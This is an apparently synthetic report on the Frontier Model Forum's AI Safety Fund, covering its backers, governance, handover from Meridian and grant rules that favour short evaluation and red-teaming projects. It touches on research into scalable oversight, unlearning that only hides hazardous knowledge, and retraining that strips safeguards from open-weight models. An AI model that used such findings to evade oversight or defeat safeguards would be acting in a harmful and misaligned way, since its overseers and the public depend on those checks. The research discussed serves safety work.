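# The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund: industry money and the time horizon of the research it pays for

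## What the AI Safety Fund is and what "research horizon" means

The AI Safety Fund is a grant programme that pays outside researchers in universities, research institutes and start-ups to study the safety of the most capable AI models. Four companies that build such models (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic backers announced it on 25 October 2023, with an initial commitment of over $10 million. Two rounds of grants have followed. Judging by the project titles, most of the grants paid for work that somebody could use fairly soon: tests of what present models can do, ways of attacking those models, and sets of questions for comparing them. The companies' money may be the reason, but that claim combines several things that need separating first.

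### The Forum behind the Fund

The Fund grew out of the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit industry body that the same four companies had introduced three months earlier, on 26 July 2023. Under US tax law, the Forum is a business association (a 501(c)(6)) rather than a charity (a 501(c)(3)). Its members pay for it through fees and have representatives on its board, though it says in *Our mission* that it does not lobby. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, bringing the membership to six.

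According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. It must also show that it supports AI safety research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to at least three years of financial support for the Forum's safety work. Paying for outside safety research is therefore partly a condition of membership.

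The Forum has three mandates. It identifies best practices and supports standards for the safety and security of frontier AI, advances the science of the subject, and helps companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Fund comes under the science mandate. In October 2023 the Forum also listed a fourth aim, using AI to address society's biggest challenges, but it no longer does. Across all three mandates, the Forum concentrates on severe risks to public safety from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. Many researchers use "AI safety" to cover more than these risks.

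### The launch

On 25 October 2023, the companies announced the creation of the Fund and named Chris Meserole, who had run an AI and emerging technology initiative at the Brookings Institution, as the Forum's first executive director. The Fund's philanthropic partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (the former chief executive of Google) and Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype). The Forum's later notices list Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences, instead of Schmidt himself. When the Fund was announced, the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed, according to a footnote in *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), OpenAI's copy of the joint text.

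The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives the Fund's primary focus as "supporting the development of new model evaluations and techniques for red teaming AI models", with attention to potentially dangerous capabilities. It also links the Fund to a pledge the companies had made at the White House earlier that year.

The Fund's emphasis on testing was there in its first announcement, so it didn't develop after the companies saw the proposals. But the philanthropists also put their names to that announcement, and it doesn't show who wanted the focus or whether anyone argued for another one.

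### The vocabulary of testing

For purposes of membership, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged on ordinary performance benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A new model can therefore qualify even if rivals have released better ones within the past year. The Forum chose this broad definition to let more companies join. Legislators instead use the amount of computation that goes into training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 arithmetic operations in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York. Unlike the Forum's standard, which rises as models improve, these thresholds stay the same unless the law is amended.

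A *deployed model* is one that its maker has released for use, such as the model that replies when a customer opens ChatGPT. A successor still in training does not count. *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, which the Frontier Model Forum published in April 2024, limits the Fund's grants to projects on "deployed versions" of frontier models.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or of what it tends to do by default. For example, one of the Fund's second-round grants went to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of computer-using AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

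The Frontier Model Forum defines *red-teaming* as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Red-teamers keep changing their approach until one works, whereas standard evaluations usually treat every model the same way. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a grant to the company Faculty AI to automate red-teaming for biological dangers.

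The Fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that different models' scores can be compared. This one has 322 questions about the practical troubleshooting of experiments with viruses, and many of them use original micrographs and photographs.

A high score on such a test doesn't show whether a person with bad intentions and little training would get further with the model's help than with a search engine. An *uplift study* examines this directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help. Morgan State University's second-round project, for example, compares how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

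These terms overlap. A benchmark is a kind of evaluation, and people use red-teaming to find out what an evaluation should cover. The firm Nemesys Insights holds a grant for a single project that includes both a benchmark and an uplift study.

### Research horizon

The *research horizon* of a project is the time between funding it and somebody being able to use its results. It can be longer than the grant, as when a mathematician spends a one-year grant on a theorem that nobody finds a use for until 2050, or shorter, as when a ten-year monitoring project produces usable results every month. The Fund's later calls required projects to finish within a year. That rule doesn't exclude research with a long horizon, though it probably discourages the people who do it.

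Testing a released model for dangerous skills has about the shortest horizon in the field. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, took at most about fourteen months. The Forum announced the first round of grants on 1 April 2024 and reported in *Latest from the FMF* in June 2025 that the test was complete. By the end of 2025, companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers could use SecureBio's questions to test any model they chose. But such results also go out of date quickly, because a score describes only one model and a question set stops being informative once every new model gets nearly everything right.

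Methods for supervising the next generation of models take longer. A person can check a page of a model's work, but would struggle to check a hundred thousand lines of code, or an argument in a field where the model knows more than they do. Researchers call work on this problem *scalable oversight*. They can try out methods now, for instance by giving laypeople an AI assistant and seeing whether they can then judge answers that would normally take an expert. But they can't fully test these methods until models surpass the experts too. The horizon is therefore one or two model generations, and depends on how fast companies build those models.

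The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, did ask for work like this. Under scalable oversight, it lists methods for letting AI systems do some of the overseeing and techniques for helping human overseers keep up. Judging by its title, at least one second-round grant, on oversight of networks of many agents, seems to respond to that request. So the Fund has at least requested research that looks beyond today's products.

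The mathematical theory of agents that do not yet exist is further out still. A theorist might ask under what conditions an agent that can rewrite its own program would keep its original goal, or whether it would let its makers correct that goal. With no system to test, the theorist defines an idealised agent, proves something about it, and hopes the proof will apply to whatever engineers eventually build. This is *speculative research*, meaning that its usefulness depends on future systems or unproven theory, and there is a high chance that it yields nothing anyone can use.

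People do fund bets of roughly this kind. A September 2026 notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, that plans to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January, though it is unclear how many of them will work on the theory of agents. OpenAI made the general case for such bets in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British government research fund. It argued for "research that would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

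### Near-term and useful to the company

Research can pay off soon without serving the companies, or the reverse, but it often does both. A virology benchmark, for example, is ready within a year or so, and a company's safety team can run it before the next release.

Near-term research can have little benefit for the company it examines. For example, an outside group might spend six months checking the safety claims in a company's published documents and find that several don't hold up. A regulator could use those findings the day they came out. The company might learn something from them, but for commercial reasons it would probably have preferred that nobody had checked.

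The opposite case is a reliable way of supervising models two generations from now. Nobody could use it for years, but if it worked, it would be worth a great deal to a company that would otherwise have to hold those models back. The British government makes this argument openly. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, presents progress on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend, including as they become more capable) as building trust and so supporting the adoption of AI.

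These mixed cases matter because the two obvious explanations of the Fund's emphasis lead to different predictions about them. If the emphasis came from the companies' interests, we would expect the Fund to be fairly open to long-horizon work that could help a member and reluctant to fund quick work that could embarrass one. If it came from ordinary impatience, which any grantmaker with $10 million and a wish to show results might have, we would expect roughly the reverse. Short-horizon projects that are also useful to the companies fit both explanations, so we can't use them alone to tell which is right.

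Either way, the issue is an *agenda effect*, a sponsor's influence on which questions researchers study. A *result effect* is a sponsor's influence on what a study finds. A fund can have a large agenda effect without having any result effect.

### Timeline

- **25 October 2023.** The four companies and their philanthropic partners announce the Fund.
- **1 April 2024.** The Forum announces the first round of grants, for researchers whom the Fund had approached itself. Twelve recipients share $4 million.
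- **November and December 2024.** The Fund publishes its requests for proposals (open calls that set out what a funder will pay for and on what terms) for the second round. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity date from November, and the call on AI agents, which also covers synthetic media, from December.
- **June 2025.** The Meridian Institute, which had run the Fund from the start, announces that it is closing, and the Forum takes over the management.
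- **11 December 2025.** The Forum announces the 11 recipients of the second round. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), it had awarded the grants in November, for a total of more than $5.2 million.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, as of 10 September 2026, has no notice about the Fund later than December 2025, though the Forum published six issue briefs between January and July 2026 on subjects such as the security of AI agents. Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly plan a separate body to set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a report by The Information that Stan's own outlet had not verified. The only published plan for the money still in the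 Fund is a sentence on the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, which reserves it for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks".

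## Who paid for the Fund and who decided

The Frontier Model Forum has given two figures for the money put into the Fund. At the launch, it promised over $10 million as an initial commitment. In its 2024–25 annual report, it called the Fund a $12 million initiative. Both figures may describe the same sum, since the Forum was still using "over $10 million" when it announced the second round of grants in December 2025. Later gifts or interest could also explain the difference.

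The two rounds of grants add up to a little over $9.2 million. If the $12 million total is right, about $2.8 million remained after the second round, minus the cost of running the Fund.

### What each backer gave

The Forum names the eight backers in its launch announcement, in its annual report and on the Fund's web page, but it doesn't give the size of anyone's contribution in any of them. Siviq, a website that republishes data from Form 990, the public tax return that most US non-profits file each year, has the Forum's return for July 2023 to June 2024. In that year the Forum took in $2,000,000 in membership dues, received no contributions and paid no grants. The Fund's first round of grants was announced during the same year, so the backers' money evidently went to the administrator without passing through the Forum's accounts.

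The likely recipient was Meridian Prime, the arm of the Meridian Institute that administered the Fund. According to Siviq, Meridian Prime had revenue of $13.1 million in 2024, spent $1.9 million and ended the year with net assets of $11.2 million. Those net assets equal the year's surplus to the dollar, which suggests that it began the year with nothing, as a new organisation would. The figures cover everything Meridian Prime did, so the $13.1 million may include money that wasn't for the Fund. Its spending was less than half of the $4 million in first-round grants, so most of those grants must appear in another year's accounts.

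According to a profile of Meridian Prime on Impala, another website with data on non-profits, no single funder supplied half or more of that revenue. If so, nobody gave more than about $6.5 million that year. But ChatGPT wrote the profile, so it deserves little weight.

OpenAI's is the only individual share with an available figure, and that figure is second-hand. According to AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, OpenAI's nonprofit gave the Fund $1 million in 2024, its largest single grant that year. AllMind aggregates news, so the figure is tentative, and OpenAI may have given more in another year or through the company itself. If each of the four companies had given $1 million, they would have supplied a third of $12 million and the philanthropists the rest, but there is no evidence that the companies gave equal amounts.

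The split between company and philanthropic money helps show whose preferences the Fund reflects. If the companies gave nine-tenths of the money, the philanthropists would have had little bargaining power, and the focus on testing would be hard to separate from what the companies wanted. If the companies gave a third, the philanthropists could have insisted on other subjects, so their support for this one would suggest that they wanted it too, or at least didn't mind. The foundations' tax returns, which have to list their grants, are the obvious place to look for more information about the split.

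### Meridian and the advisory committee

The Meridian Institute was a non-profit consultancy that helped organisations work together on difficult public problems. Five partners founded it in Dillon, Colorado, in 1997. They worked at first on conflicts over land, air and water, according to the institute's *About Meridian*, and later on subjects including climate, food systems and public health. An organisation like this knows how to run a grant programme and bring together people who disagree, but it would probably have needed outside help to judge a proposal on removing dangerous knowledge from a model, for example.

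Some of that help was to come from the companies. In the launch announcement, the Frontier Model Forum said that Meridian's work would be supported by an advisory committee of independent outside experts, "experts from AI companies", and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), published the next day, describes a partnership with the Forum that would draw on the member companies' technical and operational expertise. So Meridian was independent in the sense that it was a separate organisation, but it was meant to work closely with the companies.

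The same notice is unclear about who was to set the Fund's strategy. In it, Meridian said the Fund would establish an advisory board to guide its strategy and priorities, but a day earlier the Forum had used almost the same sentence about an advisory board for the Forum itself. The Fund and the Forum may each have planned a board, or someone at Meridian may have adapted the Forum's sentence and changed its subject. Neither organisation explained how a strategy board would relate to the committee advising on grants.

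The committee's powers are just as unclear. The Forum didn't say how many seats the companies would have, whether the committee would vote on grants, or whether Meridian could overrule it. One task appears in the announcement of the first round, an update from Meridian Prime that the Forum published. The committee would give guidance on any opportunities to share the work beyond posting results on the Fund's website. This is a fairly mild power, since advice on who hears about a finding can affect its reception but can't change the finding.

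The Fund's calls for the second round mention "grant evaluators" but do not give their names or employers. They were to judge each proposal on eight criteria, including feasibility, ethics and the applicants' technical record. The page headings of the biosecurity call still carry the title of a different document, a May 2024 draft of terms of reference for what appears to be a technical review. Meridian was therefore probably setting up a separate group of technical reviewers about six months before the call opened. It is unknown whether that group included anyone from the companies.

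The Fund also had some influence over other funders' money. In its biosecurity call, it told applicants that it might share strong proposals with other philanthropists if the applicants agreed. A rejected project could therefore still find a backer, and the Fund's evaluators would have helped choose which projects got that chance.

### The promise of independence

All three calls, on cybersecurity (Meridian Prime, 2024), biosecurity and AI agents, contain the same two sentences. These state that the Fund is independent of its funders and that an applicant's critical views of those funders won't rule out a grant.

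The promise is worth having, but it covers only applicants' opinions. A researcher who had publicly attacked Google's safety record could still apply. It's less clear what would happen to a proposal to check Google's safety claims one by one, because the evaluators could reject it as outside the call's subject without holding the applicant's views against them. The promise also applies only to the decision to award a grant, not to what happens if a grantee later finds something embarrassing.

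Applicants also had to comply with the Fund's conflict-of-interest policy and confirm in advance that they could sign its grant agreement. A conflict-of-interest policy can require a company's employee to leave the discussion when the committee considers a project on that company's model. A grant agreement can let a funder read a paper before publication, ask for changes, or delay it. If the funding affected results, it would most likely do so through terms like these, and the public calls don't give them in detail.

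The publication terms in the calls lean towards openness. In its call on AI agents, the AI Safety Fund asked for results to be released under open-source licences where possible, and applicants who wanted to limit access had to justify this by a risk of harm or a threat to privacy. Applicants also had to explain how they would handle security-sensitive findings. The calls on biosecurity and AI agents neither give the companies a right to see results early nor rule one out.

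Some results are worth checking before release, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself help someone make one. Nemesys Insights, a first-round grantee, built a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The Forum said in its annual report that the release of the prompts was awaiting an "information hazard review", a check for knowledge that could help someone cause harm, but it didn't name the reviewer. Few people would object to a review by outside biosecurity specialists, but the arrangement would need clearer limits if the companies whose models the prompts test had a say.

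### The handover to the Forum

On 12 May 2025, some weeks before the date the Forum gives, Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing. Its pipeline of work had shrunk, money for US non-profits had become scarce, and its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said it was "out of runway". Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff and finish by the end of September. It hoped to transfer some projects to other organisations.

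Meridian ran out of money for reasons that, by its own account, had nothing to do with AI, so the Forum didn't push it out. A university, a foundation or another non-profit could in principle have replaced it, but the Fund's transition notice, which survives in an unofficial copy of its home page, doesn't mention any alternatives to the Forum. In the notice, the Fund praises the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and says the Forum can steer research money towards new safety concerns as they arise. On the same page, the Fund still described itself as independently administered by Meridian. The Fund was now treating closeness to the companies as a qualification for administering it, although having a separate administrator had earlier been part of its appeal.

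The Forum took over from Meridian in the middle of the second round. Applicants had submitted their proposals by the end of January 2025, under Meridian's calls and its promise of independence. The Forum made the awards in November. It later described the selection as a "rigorous review process" covering more than 100 proposals, but it didn't name the reviewers or say whether they had finished before the handover. If Meridian's evaluators had already ranked the proposals and the Forum followed their ranking, the change of manager made little difference to this round. If the Forum started the review again, it made the decision on proposals that applicants had submitted under Meridian's assurance.

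The people who now govern the Fund's manager all work for companies that build frontier models. The Forum's annual report lists the following board:

| Director | Company | Job title | Company backed the Fund at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natasha Crampton | Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer | Yes |
| Michael Sellitto | Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs | Yes |
| Owen Larter | Google DeepMind | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs | Yes |
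| Sasha Baker | OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy | Yes |
| Nicole Foster | Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML | No |
| Polina Zvyagina | Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance | No |

Four of the six directors have jobs in policy or public affairs, and none has a title that suggests they run a research group. The philanthropists who helped pay for the Fund have no seat because each of the Forum's voting members appoints one director, according to its tax return. The companies will therefore keep control of the board unless the members change the rules.

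That return also lists four of the five voting directors at the time as independent, which could mislead a casual reader. On a Form 990, the word means roughly that a director doesn't receive pay from the organisation or do significant business with it, so an employee of Google or Microsoft can easily qualify. The Forum also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which directors sign an annual statement and some of them disclose financial interests and family ties. Such a policy can identify a conflict when a director's spouse runs a company applying for a grant. It does little about the larger conflict, because these directors hold their seats as representatives of their employers.

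### What changed on the Fund's web page

The Frontier Model Forum rewrote its web page about the Fund after the handover. It had described the Fund there as "administered independently by Meridian Prime", but the new page names the Forum as the manager and omits the word "independently".

Removing it was honest, since a body run by the companies could hardly call itself independent of them. The Forum still describes the research as independent, and that can be true, because a university team can design its own study and publish what it finds even when the sponsor picked the topic. But there is now no separate organisation between the companies and the researchers, so the research's independence depends on the terms of the grant and the conduct of the people involved.

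Two smaller edits concern the Fund's future. The invitation for researchers interested in later rounds to fill in a form is gone, leaving only the plan for narrowly scoped projects. The description of the Fund's support also changed from "comes from" its backers to "has come from". The change of tense is weak evidence, but together the edits suggest that the Fund is spending its last money and isn't planning another large open call.

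### Control and its use

The companies' formal control of the Fund has grown. Until mid-2025, another organisation ran it, while the companies had money in it and a promised place on an advisory committee. Since then, a body whose board they appoint has managed it directly. The public documents contain no evidence that the companies used either position to block, alter or pick a particular grant.

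That absence is weak evidence, because nobody would have announced in a press release that a company's expert had talked a committee out of funding something. Checking would require the committee's minutes, the scores of the unsuccessful proposals and a record of who withdrew from which discussions. The Forum's announcements include none of these. Most boards also leave the choice of individual grants to staff, so it would be wrong to assume that six policy executives reviewed 100 proposals themselves.

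The handover to the Forum can't have caused the focus on testing, because that focus dates from the launch and the second-round proposals had been submitted months before the Forum took over. If the companies shaped that focus, they did so earlier, either when the eight backers agreed on the launch text or through the advisory committee. A round that the Forum designed and ran from start to finish would better show what direct control changes, but the Forum hasn't announced one.

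### A small fund with rich backers

The Fund is large compared with the Forum, which now manages it. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, so the $12 million Fund is more than twice the Forum's revenue for both years combined. (A flat fee of $500,000 from four members and then six would produce those revenues, but this is only an inference from the totals.) The Forum spent just over $1 million in its first year and hired its first employee below the executive director in March 2024. An organisation that small could hardly have run a grant programme alone, and this may be why Meridian was brought in, rather than any wish for independence.

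The Fund is tiny compared with the companies. An equal eighth of $12 million would be $1.5 million. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so either would collect that amount in minutes. The natural criticism is that companies this rich could have paid many times more without noticing, and that such a small contribution buys good publicity cheaply.

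A few million dollars can support a lot of research in a small field, but that doesn't answer the criticism of how little the companies gave. In the biosecurity call, the Fund expected to give each project between $350,000 and $600,000, enough to pay a small team for a year. At most $600,000 each, $12 million would pay for at least 20 projects. But the Fund turned away roughly nine in ten of the second-round proposals. Some were surely weak, but unless nearly all of them were, a bigger fund would have found more good work to support.

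The Fund's size didn't force it to favour short projects, either. With $10 million, it could have supported four teams at $500,000 a year for five years. That would have meant far fewer grants and a much worse outcome if one team failed. It would also have needed an administrator for all five years, and Meridian announced its closure less than 19 months after the launch. A five-year grant that began in April 2024 would have run for more than three years after Meridian closed.

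## How the Fund's rules limited the subject and length of research

The Fund could have afforded a few long projects, but its rules didn't allow them. They also restricted which AI models researchers could study, which probably excluded more speculative research than the time limit did. The Fund published both restrictions in a notice to researchers in April 2024 and three calls for proposals that November and December.

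### The first round

Meridian Prime, which then ran the Fund, set out the terms of the first round in the April notice on the Frontier Model Forum's website. The round was open only to "solicited grantees", who would work on new methods for assessing what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, including evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarking. The Fund as a whole would pay only for research on deployed versions of frontier models.

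A new fund can start sooner by inviting people it already knows than by advertising and reading many proposals. Invitations may also be safer when the work involves biological weapons, because the administrator can check who will handle the material. But they exclude researchers the Fund doesn't know about and ideas it hasn't considered. In April 2024, those researchers could only use a form to register interest or comment on the planned agenda.

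The focus on evaluation allowed work like SecureBio's virology test. It excluded work such as making models refuse dangerous requests more reliably, since that would change a model rather than measure it. There is a good argument for starting with measurement, because without a test nobody can tell whether a safeguard works.

In the same notice, Meridian described the Fund's purpose much more broadly. It hoped to attract people who would help "build frontier models aligned with human values", and it promised that later open calls would cover identifying serious risks, assessing strategies against them, and putting safeguards in place. The limit to evaluation methods was therefore temporary, but Meridian didn't suggest that it would also lift the limit to deployed models.

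### What the three calls asked for

The Fund opened its biosecurity and cybersecurity calls on 18 November 2024, with proposals due on 20 January 2025. The call on AI agents opened on 16 December and closed on 31 January. This left little time to prepare a proposal, especially for academics who heard about the calls late. The University of California, Santa Cruz sent its researchers a notice of the first two calls on 4 December, less than seven weeks before the deadline (UCSC, 2024). A group that already had a plan could meet these deadlines more easily than one starting from an open question.

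The three calls list 15 topics in total. By a rough count, nine are requests for tests of some kind. The Fund presented the topics as examples and also invited proposals on "other relevant topics", so the lists show what it wanted but did not strictly limit what it could accept.

Four of the six topics in the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call involve testing whether models could help someone hide the making of a weapon, operate specialist biological design software, carry out harmful research, or obtain dangerous viruses. The other two cover safeguards.

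One of those safeguards is *unlearning*, which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model after training. The call's reading list for this topic includes *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), which shows how hard this is. Deeb and Roger applied several unlearning methods, retrained the model on some of the facts it should have lost, and tested it on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

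The other safeguard is *tamper resistance*. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can retrain it and remove its protections. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this by training a model against simulated attacks. Averaged across 26 types of retraining attack, their model answered 35% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 61% to 66% for models protected by four other methods and 25% for guessing. The protection also lowered the model's score on general knowledge from 67% to 55%. A method like this could be useful for longer than a test score because developers could apply it to later models.

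The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call is closer to the first round. Three of its four topics are tests of how well models can attack computer systems, how much they help human attackers and defenders, and how well they deceive people through phishing and similar tricks. The fourth is better methods for forecasting AI's effect on cybersecurity. None of the four covers developing new safeguards, although one of the call's stated aims was to develop "safety measures".

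In its call for research on agents, the AI Safety Fund asked researchers to build more: secure digital identities for agents, records of who had changed a deployed agent, and ways of supervising them. It also asked for tests of unexpected behaviour, and tests of watermarks and other labels for AI-generated media. Most of this would be useful as soon as businesses started relying on agents.

Scalable oversight is the topic with the longest time horizon. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which is on the call's reading list, proposes a way to test oversight methods on current models. The method uses tasks on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, and the experts check the answers only at the end.

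In a simplified trial, Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys in place of experts. People working with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results for each of the two tasks came from only four people, but the trial showed how a researcher could study a future problem with an existing model. Long-horizon work of this kind could fit most easily within the agent call.

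### Which models researchers could study

In the cybersecurity and agent calls, the Fund required projects to focus on "frontier AI models and their deployed versions". This wording is looser than the April notice's and could be read as allowing work on unreleased frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model, which the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls link to, doesn't require release either. But outside researchers can rarely get access to unreleased models, so the difference probably mattered little to most applicants.

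The biosecurity call allowed a wider range of subjects. Projects could focus on frontier models, "their applications, or relevant tools", such as biological design software. A team could therefore have studied a program that designs proteins, even though the program isn't a general-purpose model. The evaluators would still have judged whether the work applied directly to frontier models and their use in biology.

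Such a rule makes sense for reasons unrelated to the funders' interests. Outsiders can get access to released models, and other researchers can repeat the experiments. The public is already exposed to whatever risks these models carry. Results from a small model may also not hold for a large one.

A strict version of the rule excludes tests of a model before its release, when a bad result could still delay the launch. A company or regulator can reduce this loss by reusing a test developed on one model to evaluate its successor. The rule is a greater obstacle to research about systems that don't exist yet and to experiments with small models.

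The Fund excluded small models, but its own reading list included papers that relied on one. Deeb and Roger worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and Tamirisa and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of the same model. It didn't meet the Forum's definition of a frontier model when the biosecurity call opened, because it was well behind GPT-4, which had been available for over a year and a half.

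Both teams needed a model whose weights they could change, and the makers of the leading commercial models don't usually publish theirs. A larger open model might have met the definition, but experiments on it would have cost much more. Because the Fund had asked for research like this, its evaluators may have accepted small models where the method seemed likely to work on larger ones, but the Fund didn't say so in the call.

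### One year and a fixed budget

All three calls limited projects to one year. The maximum budget was $600,000 for projects on biosecurity and cybersecurity and $500,000 for projects on agents. The Fund initially planned to make eight to ten grants across biosecurity and cybersecurity.

A year is enough to write a set of test questions, have experts check them and test several models on them. It is too short for a doctorate, or for following the same group of workers as they get used to successive models. A one-year grant also makes hiring difficult, because a good researcher may not move to another city for a job that ends in twelve months. The Fund didn't offer renewals in any of the calls, so applicants with longer plans couldn't count on a second year.

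The time limit also has ordinary benefits. It spreads the risk over more teams and keeps tests of current models from arriving too late to be useful.

Funders without company money also give one-year grants. Funds for Individuals, a website that lists grants, describes what appears to be a British government programme offering £200,000 for 12 months. Applicants could study problems that frontier AI might pose for society two to five years ahead. So a one-year grant can pay for research on a more distant problem, though these were seed grants and the funder planned larger awards later.

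A programme with a small budget can still fund multi-year projects. *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a listing with a September 2025 deadline, describes one that accepts both short and multi-year projects. It awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, about as much as the Fund gave in its whole second round. But that programme expects to make awards every year, whereas the Fund had a single pot of money and no promise of more.

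The Fund was also slow to choose projects. Proposals were due in January 2025, and the Forum announced the grants on 11 December. A year-long project that started then would finish nearly two years after the proposal deadline. By that time, a model that was new when the proposal was written might have been replaced more than once. If the Fund wanted quick results, deciding faster would have helped as much as funding shorter projects.

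The size of the grants may also have discouraged some theorists. The planned range for biosecurity and cybersecurity grants starts at $350,000, and a mathematician working alone mostly needs a salary, which can be far less. That range suits a team that has to pay for computing, expert reviewers or experiment participants. The agent call has no such minimum.

### Milestones and practical use

A proposal that met these conditions still had to compete on the Fund's eight criteria. Two of them, feasibility and impact, matter most for speculative research. Neither excludes a proposal outright, and the Fund didn't publish their weights, so a proposal that scored poorly on one might still have been funded.

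To show feasibility, applicants needed a clear timeline with "well-defined milestones" and a plan for likely problems. This is normal in grantmaking, since funders need to know whether a project is on course. The requirement makes theory harder to make a case for, but doesn't rule it out. A benchmark team can promise 100 questions by March and 300 by June, while a theorist who can't promise a proof by June could still promise to survey earlier results, try a simple case and publish whatever they find.

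The criterion for impact includes the "practical applicability" of the expected results and whether people could implement them in real-world settings. Those people needn't work for an AI company, so a test that a regulator or hospital could use would qualify. A test whose results reflected badly on the company whose model it examined might qualify too. The criterion also has a public purpose, because charitable money can easily go to papers that nobody uses.

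How badly speculative research would do depends on what the evaluators meant by impact. Suppose one project has an 80% chance of producing a benchmark worth one unit of benefit, and another has a 2% chance of producing a theory worth 100 units. The theory has the higher expected value, at 2 units against 0.8, but an evaluator who asks whether the results could be used in practice will probably choose the benchmark. The Fund's wording suggests judging projects by practical use, although an evaluator could have judged them by expected value.

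The Fund was open to applicants without a record in AI safety if their project was "particularly well-scoped and promising", and suggested that they name experienced advisers. That standard would have been easier to meet with a precise experiment than with a large, vague question, even though new fields often begin with such questions.

### Five proposals under the agent call

The table shows how the agent call's conditions apply to five invented proposals, each costing less than $500,000. The term *interpretability* in the fourth proposal means studying how a model's internal workings produce its answers.

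| Invented proposal | Conditions that stop it | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A one-year safety benchmark for a released agent | None | Little, provided the agent runs on a frontier model |
| A one-year oversight experiment on a released model | None | Evaluators might ask whether a simple chat model counts as an agent, but scalable oversight is a listed topic |
| A three-year mathematical theory of agency | The one-year limit; the focus on frontier models; direct application to those models | Very little: a one-year version would still fail the other two conditions |
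| One year of interpretability work on small research models | The focus on frontier models; perhaps direct application | Some: the applicant could add tests on a frontier model or argue that the method would carry over |
| A one-year conceptual study of systems not yet built | The focus on frontier models; direct application; the requirement for technical research | A little: the applicant could turn it into a study of how current agents might develop |

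The invitation to propose "other relevant topics" wouldn't have made any of the last three eligible. It widened the range of subjects, but applicants still had to meet the separate conditions on models, length and type of research.

None of these three would have become eligible if the Fund had dropped only its one-year limit. If it had instead dropped its conditions about frontier models, the interpretability project would have qualified, and perhaps the conceptual study too, if the evaluators accepted it as technical. The theory would also have needed the time limit dropped or a much shorter plan. The conditions about frontier models are therefore a greater obstacle than the time limit for work far from current products.

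Other examples would make the time limit look more important. A three-year study of how people's reliance on released agents changes, for instance, might meet every condition except the one on length. The Fund hasn't published the rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell how many failed on each condition. They also can't tell how many researchers read the calls and didn't apply.

The evaluators had some freedom and may have used it. One of the second-round grants the Frontier Model Forum announced went to the University of Toronto for work on how sanctions regulate groups of interacting AI agents. Judging by its title, the project is closer to basic research than a benchmark is, though it still concerns systems that people can already build.

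It isn't clear whether the same conditions apply to the remaining money, which the Frontier Model Forum has reserved for narrowly scoped work on "urgent bottlenecks". A missing piece of theory could be a bottleneck, but a theorist would have to show that it was urgent and that a small project could produce it.

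## What the grants paid for and what the studies found

Under those rules, the Fund made 23 grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, 12 recipients shared $4 million in the first round and 11 shared more than $5.2 million in the second. The average grant therefore rose from about $333,000 to about $473,000.

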